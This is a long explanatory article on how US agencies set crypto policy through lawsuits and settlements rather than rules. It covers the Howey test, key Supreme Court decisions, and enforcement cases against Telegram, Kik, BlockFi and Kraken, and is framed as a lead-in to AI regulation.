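# Regulation by enforcement in crypto and what it predicts for AI in the United States

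## How US agencies make policy by rule, by case and by settlement

Regulation by enforcement means setting an industry's obligations through lawsuits and settlements under existing law instead of through new rules. In the United States, most people who use the term are critics complaining that an agency has punished conduct nobody had clearly prohibited. Agency officials often reject the label. The practice became the subject of a long public fight between 2017 and 2024, when federal regulators governed crypto (digital tokens recorded on shared online ledgers) mainly by suing and settling with the firms that sold or traded them. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question, because Congress has passed no general AI statute and federal and state authorities are applying older consumer-protection and competition laws to AI companies.

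Three federal agencies matter most here. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), founded in 1934, regulates the markets in stocks, bonds and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, swaps and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and, with the Justice Department, enforces competition law.

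### Where the phrase came from

The SEC was making policy through enforcement cases before the practice was called "regulation by enforcement". In the early 1960s Manuel Cohen, later the SEC's chairman, argued that individual cases were sometimes better than rules for announcing new policy. As chairman he told enforcement lawyers to develop a series of cases from which clear principles would emerge, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division*. The SEC relied on cases partly because it had limited money. In 1974 its enforcement division had 165 attorneys, accountants and analysts to police the largest securities markets in the world, so it put special effort into a few cases that would serve as a lesson to everyone else. As its lawyers tried newer legal theories during the 1970s, critics objected that the agency was making rules without following the rulemaking procedure.

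Roberta Karmel, a former SEC enforcement attorney who served as a commissioner from 1977 to 1980, gave the complaint its best-known early statement in *Regulation by Prosecution* (1982). According to a review published by the Cato Institute, she argued that enforcement had swallowed the agency's other functions. Opinion on her divided along lines that have changed little since. Grzebielski recalled in *A Response to Roberta Karmel's Call for a New Direction* that business welcomed her dissents, while consumer advocates called her a servant of corporate America.

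In 1990 Harvey Pitt, a former SEC general counsel, and Karen Shapiro published an article titled "Securities Regulation by Enforcement". They argued that due process requires ample warning of exactly which conduct is prohibited before the government prosecutes anyone for it. Law360's *The SEC Is Engaging In Regulation By Destruction* credits Pitt with coining the phrase that year, although the objection was already at least fifteen years old.

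In 2001 the SEC told Congress that it had considered bringing insider trading test cases to deal with companies that gave earnings news to favoured analysts before the public. It decided against "what some might call 'regulation by enforcement'" and instead made a rule with public comment. The tone had changed by 2021, when the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said, "I just call it 'enforcement'". *Regulation by Enforcement*, by the law professors Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, quotes both remarks.

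### The tools

Agencies have five main ways of telling an industry what the law requires. They differ in whom they bind, who can challenge them and how fast they work.

| Tool | Who is bound | Who can challenge it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Everyone the rule covers | Affected parties, in court, once the rule is final | Often a year or more, plus any court challenge |
| Lawsuit in federal court | The defendant; an appeal ruling also guides later cases | The defendant, at trial and on appeal | Commonly several years if nobody settles |
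| In-house adjudication | The company or person charged | That party, before the commissioners and then an appeals court | Months to years |
| Consent order | The company that signs | In practice nobody, since the signer gives up its appeal | Ends the case at once, though the investigation may have taken years |
| Guidance | Nobody, formally | Rarely anyone, until the agency acts on it | Days to months |

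Rulemaking resembles legislation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency drafts a rule, publishes the proposal, takes comments from the public, responds to them, revises the text and publishes the final version. Courts then check the agency's reasoning. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' nominations of directors because the agency had not properly weighed the costs. The decision made rules riskier to write, whereas an agency can bring a lawsuit without a cost-benefit analysis.

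In a lawsuit, the agency alleges that a particular defendant's past conduct broke the law, and a judge or jury decides. Other firms often have no chance to be heard, but a ruling on what a statute means will affect them too. In-house adjudication works similarly, except that an administrative law judge, who is an agency official, hears the evidence, and the commissioners can review the result. If the case reaches an appeals court, the judges there defer to the agency's findings of fact.

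Guidance covers less formal statements, including speeches, press releases, policy statements (non-binding explanations of how an agency reads a law) and no-action letters, in which staff say they would not recommend charges over a described plan. Staff can change their minds later, and they state in the letters that they speak only for themselves.

Agencies have legitimate reasons to prefer cases to rules. In a new market, deciding one dispute at a time limits the damage of a bad decision, and a suit can stop harm while a rule is still being drafted. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring also describe less flattering motives. An agency can pick a weak defendant, avoid hostile public comments, leave a hard choice to the courts, or freeze a line of business just by filing suit, since other firms may drop a product before any judge has ruled. Evidence of such motives is thin in any single case because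 agencies seldom explain why they chose one tool over another, and outsiders can rarely obtain their internal deliberations.

### From investigation to order

Before a firm acts as an exchange, the law requires it to register with the SEC by making certain filings and disclosures. When SEC staff suspect that a trading platform should have registered, they first ask for documents. If the SEC then issues a formal order of investigation, the staff can subpoena records and take sworn testimony. Once they believe they have a case, they usually send a Wells notice, a letter setting out the charges they intend to recommend, named after John Wells, who chaired a 1972 committee on the SEC's enforcement practices. The platform may reply in writing to try to persuade the commissioners to drop the matter.

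Settlement talks tend to begin around this point or earlier. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring compare the agency in these talks to a prosecutor extracting a plea deal, at times before it has charged anyone. The platform weighs a fine it can afford against years of legal fees and nervous customers. If it agrees to settle and the commissioners approve, the agency publishes a consent order that describes the conduct, names the provision violated and sets the penalty and future obligations. The platform usually admits nothing, and no judge has decided whether the law covers what it did.

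Some judges have been uncomfortable with settlements in which the defendant neither admits nor denies the allegations. In 2011 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused to approve such a settlement between the SEC and Citigroup because an allegation neither admitted nor denied is "simply that, an allegation". An appeals court set aside his refusal in 2014.

The order formally binds only the party that signs it, but lawyers for competing platforms will read it to see what the agency regards as illegal and roughly how large the penalty is. In 2018, for example, the CFTC proposed a rule that would have changed the requirements for swap trading platforms. The industry objected, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020. A year later it settled with one company for running an unregistered platform, and on the same day its staff published an interpretation that, according to Brummer,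 Yadav and Zaring, essentially restated the abandoned proposal. This gave the rest of the industry the substance of the withdrawn rule. The FTC's privacy settlements have worked more gradually. Companies consult them when writing their own privacy policies, and the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog describe the accumulated agreements as a "common law of privacy".

### Why the courts allow it

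The legal permission comes from a dispute over a utility holding company, Federal Water Service Corporation. While its reorganisation plans were before the SEC, its managers bought preferred stock that would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. They committed no fraud and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them convert their shares. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected that order because the SEC had relied on court-made principles that did not support the decision. The SEC then reached the same result again, this time basing it on the statute and its own experience with such reorganisations.

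In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the SEC's second order. It held that the choice between a general rule and a case-by-case approach lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency", because some problems cannot be foreseen and others vary too much for one rule. But it also said that agencies should fill gaps in a statute by rule "as much as possible", and that courts must weigh the harm of applying a new standard to past conduct against the harm of letting the conduct stand. Agencies have since made far more use of this discretion than critics have made of the Court's preference for rules. Justice Robert Jackson's dissent, excerpted in The Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003), mocked the majority for crediting the SEC with accumulated experience of a problem the agency had never met before.

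The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974) extended the point to an agency that might be reversing itself. A union wanted to represent 25 purchasing staff at an aerospace plant in New York State. The labour board had long treated such staff as managers, whom the law did not protect, and an appeals court held that the board could change course only by making a rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that purchasing duties varied so much between companies that a general standard would have been of little use. It held that the board could decide the question case by case.

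The Court cautioned that relying on cases might sometimes be an abuse of discretion. It also observed that nobody in this dispute faced fines, damages or new liability for having trusted the board's earlier statements. A company that an agency wants to fine for past conduct is in a different position and can raise the question of fair notice.

Fair notice is the due-process principle that the government may not punish anyone under a law that gave no reasonable warning. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012) shows how this principle limits policy made by case. In 2001 the FCC, which regulates broadcasting, published guidance that an expletive's brevity weighed against a finding of indecency. Fox then aired two awards shows with unscripted swearing, in 2002 and 2003, and ABC aired a police drama with about seven seconds of nudity.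 In 2004 the FCC announced a stricter view in an order about another broadcaster, NBC. It then applied that view to the earlier Fox and ABC programmes and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, about $1.2 million in total.

The Court threw out the findings against both networks because they had no warning under the policy in force at the time of the broadcasts. Three years earlier, it had upheld the policy change itself as reasonable. An agency may therefore change its policy in a case against one company and apply the new policy to others from then on, but it may not punish them for what they did before the change.

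Fox and ABC had unusually good evidence, because the FCC had published the opposite position. A company facing a broad old statute on which the agency has said little must make the usually harder argument that the statute itself was too unclear to warn an ordinary person. Courts also limit how inconsistent an agency can be. A federal appeals court wrote in 1996 that an agency cannot go from case to case "like a bee buzzing from flower to flower", making up rules as it goes.

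### What changed in 2024

Two Supreme Court decisions in June 2024 changed the balance between these tools but left *Chenery* in place. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ruled 6–2 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous (SCOTUSblog, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 2024). This ended the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Courts can still consider an agency's views but are not bound by them (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

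*Loper Bright* weakened agencies more in rulemaking than in federal lawsuits. *Chevron* deference had applied mainly to rules and formal in-house decisions, and an agency that advanced a new theory in a federal lawsuit could seldom count on it. The decision therefore removed one advantage of rulemaking, and an agency deciding between a rule and a lawsuit now has less reason to choose the rule.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that common-law courts heard. The Court reasoned that this right applied because the penalties were meant to punish and securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the reasoning might undermine more than 200 statutes.

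The Court has since limited the reach of *Jarkesy*. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) traces the dispute to 2018 news reports about the misuse of phone customers' location data. After investigating, the FCC in 2024 ordered four carriers to pay roughly $196 million in all. The carriers paid, then sued, citing *Jarkesy*. On June 4, 2026 the Court ruled against them 8–1, because an FCC penalty order has no binding force until the Justice Department wins a fresh jury trial. The SEC, by contrast, had been able to collect its penalties directly, for instance by garnishing wages.

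*Jarkesy* leaves open whether companies accused of operating without registration have a right to a jury. Failure to register has no obvious common-law counterpart, and the Court has in the past allowed agencies to decide cases about such purely statutory duties without a jury. Neither 2024 decision directly affects settlements, since a company that signs a consent order gets neither a jury nor a judge's reading of the statute. But the possibility that the agency would have to convince a jury probably does strengthen a company's position in settlement talks.

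In a third decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 on June 29, 2026 that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. Members of dozens of similar commissions now likely serve on the same terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Courts will almost never review an agency's decision not to bring a case, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). A new chair can abandon a policy that exists only in an agency's cases by no longer bringing them, while repealing a rule normally requires going through notice and comment again.

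## How securities and commodities law came to cover crypto tokens

The SEC's authority over crypto rests on the term "investment contract" in the Securities Act of 1933. The Act's definition of a "security" lists investment contracts along with stocks, bonds, notes and other instruments, but Congress did not define the term. Anyone who sells a security must first register the sale by filing detailed disclosures with the SEC, unless an exemption applies. Because the list does not mention tokens, the SEC had to show that people who sold them were offering investment contracts, using a test from a case about orange groves.

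### The Howey case

In the early 1940s the W. J. Howey Company was planting about 500 acres of citrus a year in Lake County, Florida. It kept half and sold the rest to the public in narrow strips, some smaller than an acre. A sister company offered to tend the trees under a service contract, usually for ten years, that buyers could not cancel. It pooled everyone's crop, sold it and paid each owner a share of the net profits. Most buyers were business and professional people from outside Florida, and many were guests at a hotel the Howey Company owned nearby. Buyers were free to hire someone else to tend their trees, but 85% of the acreage sold in the three years to May 1943 came with the service contract.

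Howey did not register its offering because it believed it was selling land, and two lower courts agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). It defined an investment contract as an arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits to come solely from someone else's efforts. The Court treated the deeds as only a convenient way of recording each investor's share. It called the definition "flexible rather than static", which later helped the SEC apply it to tokens. It also held that an honest mistake about the law did not excuse a failure to register.

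Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He thought the lower courts had good grounds for treating the land sale and the management contract as separate deals, because every buyer had inspected the property and nine of the 51 had not signed up for the service. Crypto companies made a similar argument 70 years later, when they tried to separate a token from the promises that came with it.

### The four elements

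Courts now usually divide the Howey test into four elements, and a sale must satisfy all of them.

**An investment of money.** Cash counts, and so does anything else of value, including another cryptocurrency.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc*, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel (2020) set out two ways to prove a common enterprise in the New York courts, where the SEC brought many of its crypto cases. Either the seller pools the investors' money so that the investors gain or lose together, or their fortunes rise and fall with the seller's.

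**Buyers must expect a profit**, which can be income, such as a dividend, or a rise in the asset's price. A person who buys something to use it is not investing. Courts ask what a reasonable buyer would have expected from the seller's promises, so one customer's private motives do not decide the question.

The 1946 definition of an investment contract required profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others. Courts have since relaxed this, so the profits need only depend on other people's entrepreneurial or managerial work.

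### A worked example

Suppose a company sells 100 million tokens at $0.10 each. It plans to spend the $10 million on building a network, which does not exist yet, where people will use the tokens to pay for data storage.

The buyers have invested money. The company puts the $10 million into one project and the tokens are identical, so all holders lose together if it fails, which makes this a common enterprise. Buyers cannot use the tokens for anything yet, and someone who spends $50,000 on 500,000 of them probably doesn't have that much data to store. If the company has also promised to get the token listed on exchanges, it is hard to deny that buyers expect a profit. Only the company can build the network. The sale is very likely an investment contract. The answer might change if the network already worked, the token's price followed the price of storage, and customers could buy only what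 they needed.

Two years later, one of those buyers sells 10,000 tokens to a stranger on an exchange at $0.30 each. None of the $3,000 goes to the company. The holders' fortunes are still linked because the token's price depends on the network, but the stranger's money has not joined any pool that pays for the work. The stranger probably hopes to profit, though perhaps only because crypto prices in general are rising. Whether that profit would come from the company's efforts depends on the facts at the time. If the company still writes the software and promotes the token, the stranger may well be relying on it. If thousands of unconnected people now run the network, there may be nobody to rely on. The stranger may also never have read anything the company published.

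Supporters of SEC jurisdiction can point out that securities law covers stock market trades, even though the buyer pays another investor and not the company. Opponents can reply that the statute expressly names stock, and that a share carries legal rights against the company whoever holds it, while a token may carry none. In the Howey case, an owner who resold a strip of land with its service contract would have passed on a place in the same scheme, but selling the bare land to a farmer would have been an ordinary land sale. A token resale resembles both, because no contract passes to the new buyer, who may still expect the original company to do the work. Federal judges later reached opposite conclusions on such resales, as Block, Rivett and colleagues (2024) reported in *SEC v. the Crypto Industry*.

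Whether token resales are securities transactions matters commercially because trading on an exchange consists mostly of resales. If they were not, the SEC could still pursue companies that issued tokens, but it would have little authority over the exchanges.

### What registration would have required

If the tokens in the example are securities, section 5 of the Securities Act bars the company from selling them until it has filed a registration statement describing its business, finances, managers and risks. The company could instead use an exemption, for example by selling only to wealthy or institutional investors and restricting resale. If the SEC sues, the company must prove that it qualified for the exemption. Buyers of unregistered securities can generally demand their money back within a year.

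A platform that lists the tokens may also have to register as an exchange because it matches buyers with sellers, as a broker because it handles customers' orders, and as a clearing agency because it settles the trades. The large crypto platforms did all three jobs, which conventional stock markets divide among separate firms.

Platforms argued that the existing rules did not fit. A registered stock exchange can admit only brokers as members, but crypto customers trade directly through an app. The exchange can generally list only registered securities, and hardly any tokens were registered. Brokers must also keep customers' securities under their control, which is hard to prove when controlling a token means knowing a secret key that someone else might have copied.

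In July 2022 Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, petitioned the SEC to write new rules. According to Block and colleagues, it asked how to tell whether a token was a security and identified existing requirements that were incompatible with the technology or needlessly burdensome. In an interview that December, Gensler said "we have enough authority, I really do, in this space" to bring crypto companies into compliance. In December 2023, after it had sued Coinbase, the SEC denied the petition by three votes to two, along party lines. It said that Coinbase had not supplied the text or substance of a proposed rule and that the agency was entitled to set its own priorities.

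The industry's complaint was stronger for platforms than for token issuers. An issuer could file the same kinds of disclosures as any other start-up or sell under an exemption, even if doing so was expensive. A platform that wanted to register would have had to give up most of its listings or rebuild its business around brokers, and the denial did not explain how a platform could avoid this.

### The SEC's signals, 2017 to 2019

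When critics said the law was unclear, the SEC replied that it had been explaining its position since 2017. Its first major statement concerned The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software and had no conventional managers. In 2016 The DAO sold tokens for about $150 million worth of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund and then share the returns, but an attacker drained about a third of the money before any project began.

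The SEC (2017) concluded in a report of investigation that The DAO's tokens were securities, but it charged nobody. The holders' voting rights did not change that conclusion, because in practice holders depended on The DAO's founders and on the people the founders had chosen to screen proposals. The SEC also cautioned that the law applied whatever terminology or technology a seller used. In *How We Howey*, Hester Peirce (2019), a Republican SEC commissioner, wrote that the agency had been very clear that tokens can be securities if they meet the *Howey* test.

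The next signal was the SEC's settlement with Munchee, a small San Francisco company with an iPhone app for reviewing restaurant meals. In autumn 2017, Munchee tried to raise about $15 million by selling 225 million tokens that people would eventually be able to spend on meals and advertising. It told buyers that a "Howey analysis" had found no significant risk, but it published no such analysis. SEC staff contacted the company on the second day of sales, and it shut the offering down within hours. About 40 people had paid a total of roughly $60,000, and Munchee returned all of it.

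The SEC relied heavily on marketing when it found, in its order *In the Matter of Munchee Inc* (2017), that the company's tokens were securities. Munchee had promoted a video under the words "199% GAINS" and advertised on forums for crypto investors, including in countries where its app was unavailable, rather than to restaurant owners or its own users. The commissioners added that a token could be a security even if it already had a practical use, contrary to many sellers' assumption that calling something a "utility token" kept it outside the law. Munchee accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty. In early 2018 Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, told a Senate hearing, "I believe every ICO I've seen is a security," referring to initial coin offerings, or public sales of new tokens.

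In June 2018 William Hinman, who headed the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, gave a speech on whether a token first sold as a security could later be sold in a transaction that was not a securities transaction. According to the text reproduced in Climateer Investing's *'Ether Not A Security'* (2018), his answer was "a qualified 'yes'" for cases where no central enterprise remained, or where people bought the token only to use it. He said that current sales of Ether were not securities transactions, and the prices of Bitcoin and Ether jumped, Fortune (2018) reported.

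Under this reasoning, the storage company's token could start as a security and later stop being one, but Hinman gave no date or measurement for the change. A National Law Review article by the law firm Proskauer Rose called his remarks "tremendously important" but noted that they were not binding. Litigation over Ripple's token XRP later showed that some SEC officials had disagreed with Hinman, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Pivotal Case Shaping Cryptocurrency Regulation*. Critics also questioned his ties to a law firm connected with Ethereum, but the SEC's inspector general found that he had followed the ethics rules.

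In April 2019, SEC staff published the *Framework for "Investment Contract" Analysis of Digital Assets*, which treated the first two elements of the Howey test as usually satisfied and listed dozens of factors bearing on the others. Signs of a security included an unfinished network, a promoter who kept a stake or supported the price, and sales in quantities no user would need. Signs that a token was not a security included a working network and a price tied to the goods the token could buy. A price rise caused only by general market forces would usually not count as profit.

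The staff said the framework was their own view, not a rule or a statement by the commissioners, and that no single factor was decisive. On the same day they issued their first no-action letter for a token sale, to a private-jet company called TurnKey Jet, as Sidley's *SEC FinHub’s Digital Asset Framework* (2019) noted. TurnKey Jet's tokens cost a dollar each, and customers could spend them only on flights, so the letter was little help to most companies hoping for a tradable token. The SEC withdrew the framework in March 2026 and replaced it with a new interpretation.

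By 2019, a company selling tokens to fund an unbuilt network had fairly clear notice that it needed to register or find an exemption. Exchanges had much less guidance. The staff had written that their analysis extended to resales, but an exchange applying the factors to a particular token could reasonably have reached either conclusion about whether securities law applied.

### Telegram and Kik

Telegram, the messaging company, raised $1.7 billion in early 2018 by promising 175 wealthy and institutional buyers 2.9 billion tokens called Grams, to be delivered once it had built and launched its blockchain. The first group paid about $0.38 per token and agreed not to resell for three to 18 months after launch. The second group paid about $1.33 and could resell at launch. Telegram's pricing formula put the token at about $3.62 at launch.

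Telegram accepted that its agreements with these buyers were securities and claimed an exemption for private sales. It argued that the Grams themselves would be an ordinary currency by the time anyone resold them. The SEC sued in October 2019, shortly before the planned launch, to stop delivery of the tokens. It argued that the 175 buyers were middlemen who would pass the tokens to the public without the required disclosures.

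Castel granted the injunction on March 24, 2020. He treated the sales and the expected resales as a single scheme and judged it as of 2018, when the buyers paid. He found that they had not wanted Grams as money, since no sensible person would lock up millions of dollars for up to 18 months for a cash substitute. Telegram had warned buyers not to expect a profit, but Castel gave more weight to the discounts and its published plans to support the price. To test whether the expected profits depended on Telegram's efforts, he imagined that its team moved to the British Virgin Islands just after launch and stopped work. He concluded that the tokens would still exist but would probably never become popular enough to earn the buyers the profits they expected.

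Telegram settled that June and returned $1.2 billion to investors, according to Kutak Rock's *SEC Kicks Kik to the Curb* (2020). Some securities lawyers thought the SEC's victory also exposed how little it had done to help firms that wanted to issue or trade tokens lawfully, a criticism made in JD Supra's *Key Takeaways from the Telegram Decision*.

Kik, another messaging company, sold a token called Kin in 2017. It raised $98 million, including $50 million from selected investors before the public sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules in favor of SEC in 'initial coin offering' lawsuit* (2020). In the terms of the public sale, Kik disclaimed any continuing duty to buyers. When Kik delivered the tokens on September 26, 2017, nobody could yet buy anything with them, according to Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Kik Interactive Inc*.

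On September 30, 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the SEC without a trial in *SEC v. Kik Interactive*. He found that the undisputed facts showed Kik had sold securities without registering them. His reasoning mostly followed Castel's, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Another Significant Cryptocurrency Decision* (2020). He also rejected Kik's argument that the phrase "investment contract" was too vague to give fair notice. Kik then agreed to pay a $5 million penalty.

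Both companies had sold tokens themselves to fund unfinished projects, which is the easier of the two cases in the worked example. Castel's ruling also covered resales, but only those that Telegram had planned as part of its own fundraising. He wrote that a token used by a decentralised community, with no common enterprise behind it, was unlikely to be a security. Because both cases ended in settlements, no appeals court reviewed either decision, and other judges were free to disagree.

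### The CFTC's hook

The CFTC's authority comes from the Commodity Exchange Act, which defines "commodity" much more broadly than everyday speech does. The Act names farm products such as wheat and cotton, then adds nearly all other goods, services, rights and interests in which people trade futures, now or in the future. The definition excludes onions and cinema box-office receipts but not tokens.

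The CFTC's power depends on the kind of trade. It has full authority over derivatives, and can require trading platforms to register and set rules for them. If a platform lends retail customers money to buy a commodity, the law generally treats the purchase like a futures trade unless the customer receives the commodity within 28 days. In an ordinary spot trade, where somebody buys Bitcoin and takes it, the CFTC can act only against fraud and manipulation. It cannot require a spot exchange to register, publish disclosures or keep customers' money separate from its own.

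The CFTC first applied the definition to crypto in September 2015. A San Francisco company called Coinflip had run a website matching buyers and sellers of Bitcoin options without registering. In a settlement with the company and its chief executive that included no fine, the CFTC stated that Bitcoin and other virtual currencies were commodities. Because options are derivatives, the agency clearly had authority over the website if Bitcoin was a commodity, but no judge had examined whether it was.

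In March 2018, Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, held in *CFTC v. McDonnell* that virtual currencies were commodities and that the CFTC could pursue fraud in spot sales, even when no derivatives were involved. Patrick McDonnell had taken customers' money for crypto trading advice and purchases, then stopped responding to them. After a trial, Weinstein ordered McDonnell and his company to pay about $1.1 million.

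In *CFTC v. My Big Coin Pay*, the CFTC alleged that the defendants had taken more than $6 million by selling a virtual currency that they falsely claimed was backed by gold. The defendants replied that My Big Coin was not a commodity under the Commodity Exchange Act because nobody traded futures in it. In September 2018, Judge Rya Zobel of the federal court in Boston refused to dismiss the case. She reasoned that the Act covers classes of goods, that virtual currencies are one such class, and that people already traded futures on Bitcoin, a member of that class. Her reading would bring almost any virtual currency within the CFTC's reach without the detailed inquiry that *Howey* requires for each sale.

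A token can be a commodity and also be sold through an investment contract, so the two agencies' powers overlap. Both the CFTC and the SEC could sue over lies told in the storage company's first sale, and the SEC could also sue over the failure to register. But if later resales are not securities transactions, neither agency can require the exchange that hosts them to register, unless the exchange also offers derivatives or leveraged trades.

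## The SEC and CFTC enforcement campaign, 2015 to 2024

The SEC brought its first crypto case in July 2013, against a Texas man who ran a Ponzi scheme in Bitcoin. The CFTC brought its first, against Coinflip, in 2015. By the end of 2024 the SEC had brought 207 crypto cases, according to *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, an annual count by the litigation consulting firm Cornerstone Research. The last column of the table below combines fines, surrendered profits and interest, by year of settlement or judgment.

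| Year | SEC crypto cases | In federal court | In-house | Money ordered ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 29 | 15 | 14 | 70 |
| 2019 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 161 |
| 2020 | 29 | 18 | 11 | 1,328 |
| 2021 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 807 |
| 2022 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 241 |
| 2023 | 47 | 28 | 19 | 248 |
| 2024 | 33 | 25 | 8 | 4,982 |

Two cases account for nearly three-quarters of the money. Telegram settled for $1.24 billion in 2020. In 2024 Terraform Labs, a Singapore company whose tokens had collapsed, and its founder agreed to pay $4.55 billion after a jury found them liable for fraud. Terraform was already in bankruptcy, so the total is a poor guide to what the SEC collected. The Terraform case made up 55% of the $8.2 billion the SEC reported for all its enforcement in fiscal 2024, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Enforcement Actions Fall Significantly As Crypto and Text Message Cases Predominate*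 (2024).

The CFTC is much smaller than the SEC, and crypto made up a far larger share of its cases. The CFTC reported that 18 of the 82 cases it filed in the fiscal year ending September 2022 involved digital assets, as did 47 of 96 the following year. Gensler said crypto had made up 5% to 7% of the SEC's enforcement work since 2018. For fiscal 2024, the CFTC reported a record $17.1 billion in monetary relief, about 90% of it from judgments against two crypto exchanges, FTX and Binance.

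### Fraud cases and registration cases

Critics of regulation by enforcement seldom objected to fraud cases, and most of the SEC's crypto cases alleged fraud. Fraud claims appeared in 54% of the 70 cases brought under Clayton, whom President Trump had appointed, and in 66% of the 125 brought under Gensler up to the end of 2024. Of the 74 cases without a fraud claim, about 50 alleged an unregistered sale of securities. Clayton's SEC brought 32 of the 74 and Gensler's brought 42, in terms of similar length, so registration-only cases predated Gensler, but he aimed them at bigger businesses. Clayton's SEC had mostly pursued companies that sold tokens, while Gensler's also pursued lenders, staking services and exchanges. The median payment rose from $0.30 million under Clayton to $1.29 million under Gensler, and the commissioners split more often. Of the votes that became public, 27% were simple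 majorities under Clayton and 54% under Gensler.

Registration cases also reached judges less often. Through 2023, 79% of the SEC's crypto cases in federal court alleged fraud, compared with only 25% of its in-house cases, according to the previous year's edition of Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*. These in-house cases usually end in a consent order that the SEC publishes on the day it announces the charges. The cases that raised the least settled legal questions were therefore the most likely to end without a court ruling.

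*Decoding SEC Actions* (Luo, Xiong et al., 2024) used language models to sort the paragraphs of 226 SEC complaints by theme. It found that fraud and misuse of customers' money drove cases in every year, which supports the view that the SEC put fraud first. It also found that the SEC paid more attention to the size of unregistered sales during the price booms of 2017–18 and 2021. Complaints contain only what the agency chose to allege, and the 226 include some cases about hacking and insider trading, so the study is better evidence of the SEC's priorities than of how the industry behaved.

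### BlockFi and crypto lending

BlockFi, a New Jersey company, offered accounts in which customers lent it their crypto and received monthly interest at a variable rate. It pooled the crypto and earned money by lending it to institutions and investing it. By 2021 it held as much as $14.7 billion for these customers. In July 2021, New Jersey's securities regulator warned BlockFi that the accounts might be unregistered securities.

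On February 14, 2022, the SEC announced a settlement with BlockFi. The SEC found that BlockFi had sold its interest-bearing crypto accounts without registering them. It also found that BlockFi had operated for more than 18 months as an unregistered investment company, meaning a firm that issues securities and keeps more than 40% of its assets, excluding cash, in investment securities. Finally, it found that BlockFi's website had said for over two years that its loans to institutions were "typically" backed by collateral worth more than the loan, when most were not. BlockFi agreed to pay $50 million to the SEC and another $50 million to 32 states, to stop selling the accounts in the United States, and to comply with the investment company rules within 60 days. Its parent company said it would register a replacement product. BlockFi neither admitted nor denied the findings.

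The SEC found that BlockFi's accounts were investment contracts under the Howey test and also that they were "notes", which courts presume to be securities unless they resemble ordinary commercial loans. The second finding relied on new reasoning, since in earlier cases the seller had usually called its product a note. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Takes Aim at Crypto Lending in BlockFi Settlement* (2022) observed that the SEC had now used the test for whether a note is a security to decide whether an arrangement was a note at all, and that nobody knew how courts would respond. BlockFi settled, so no court ruled on that reasoning in its case.

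The SEC intended its settlement with BlockFi as a warning to other crypto lenders. In the SEC's *BlockFi Agrees to Pay $100 Million in Penalties* (2022), its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, told platforms with similar products to "take immediate notice" and comply. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb thought the warning applied to staking services too, and advised that compliance might involve long negotiations with SEC staff, a freeze on new business and a large fine. Coinbase had already dropped a planned lending product in September 2021 after the SEC threatened to sue. Nexo, another lender, stopped accepting new money from American customers within two weeks of the BlockFi settlement. The SEC charged it anyway in January 2023, and Nexo paid $45 million to the SEC and the states. By then, these cases and a run of lender bankruptcies had largely eliminated interest accounts for ordinary American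 crypto holders, although the SEC had made no rule about them.

Peirce voted against the BlockFi settlement. In her written dissent, Peirce (2022), she accepted that many securities lawyers had seen the case coming but objected to the remedy. The Investment Company Act bars a registered company of this kind from issuing debt, and BlockFi's accounts were debt, so it could not register and stay in the same business. It would need an exemption or a rarely used exclusion, and she called the 60-day timetable "extremely ambitious". The SEC could have written a tailored exemption, as it had in 2020 for Upstart, a consumer lending platform.

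BlockFi never completed the registration. It had more than $1 billion tied up with FTX and its sister company when they failed in November 2022, and it filed for bankruptcy that month, still owing the SEC $30 million. The SEC later agreed not to collect until BlockFi had repaid customers. Peirce had been right that the route to compliance was narrow, but the SEC had also been right about the danger, because BlockFi's customers were exposed to large borrowers whose finances they could not see.

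### Kraken and staking

Some blockchains rely on staking, in which holders lock up tokens as a deposit and help confirm transactions in return for new tokens. Kraken, a large US exchange, pooled customers' tokens and staked them for a fee, advertising returns of up to 21% a year. On February 9, 2023, the SEC charged Kraken with selling this service without registering it. Kraken settled the same day without admitting or denying the allegations. It closed the programme to American customers and paid $30 million in profits, interest and penalties, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Settles With Kraken* (2023).

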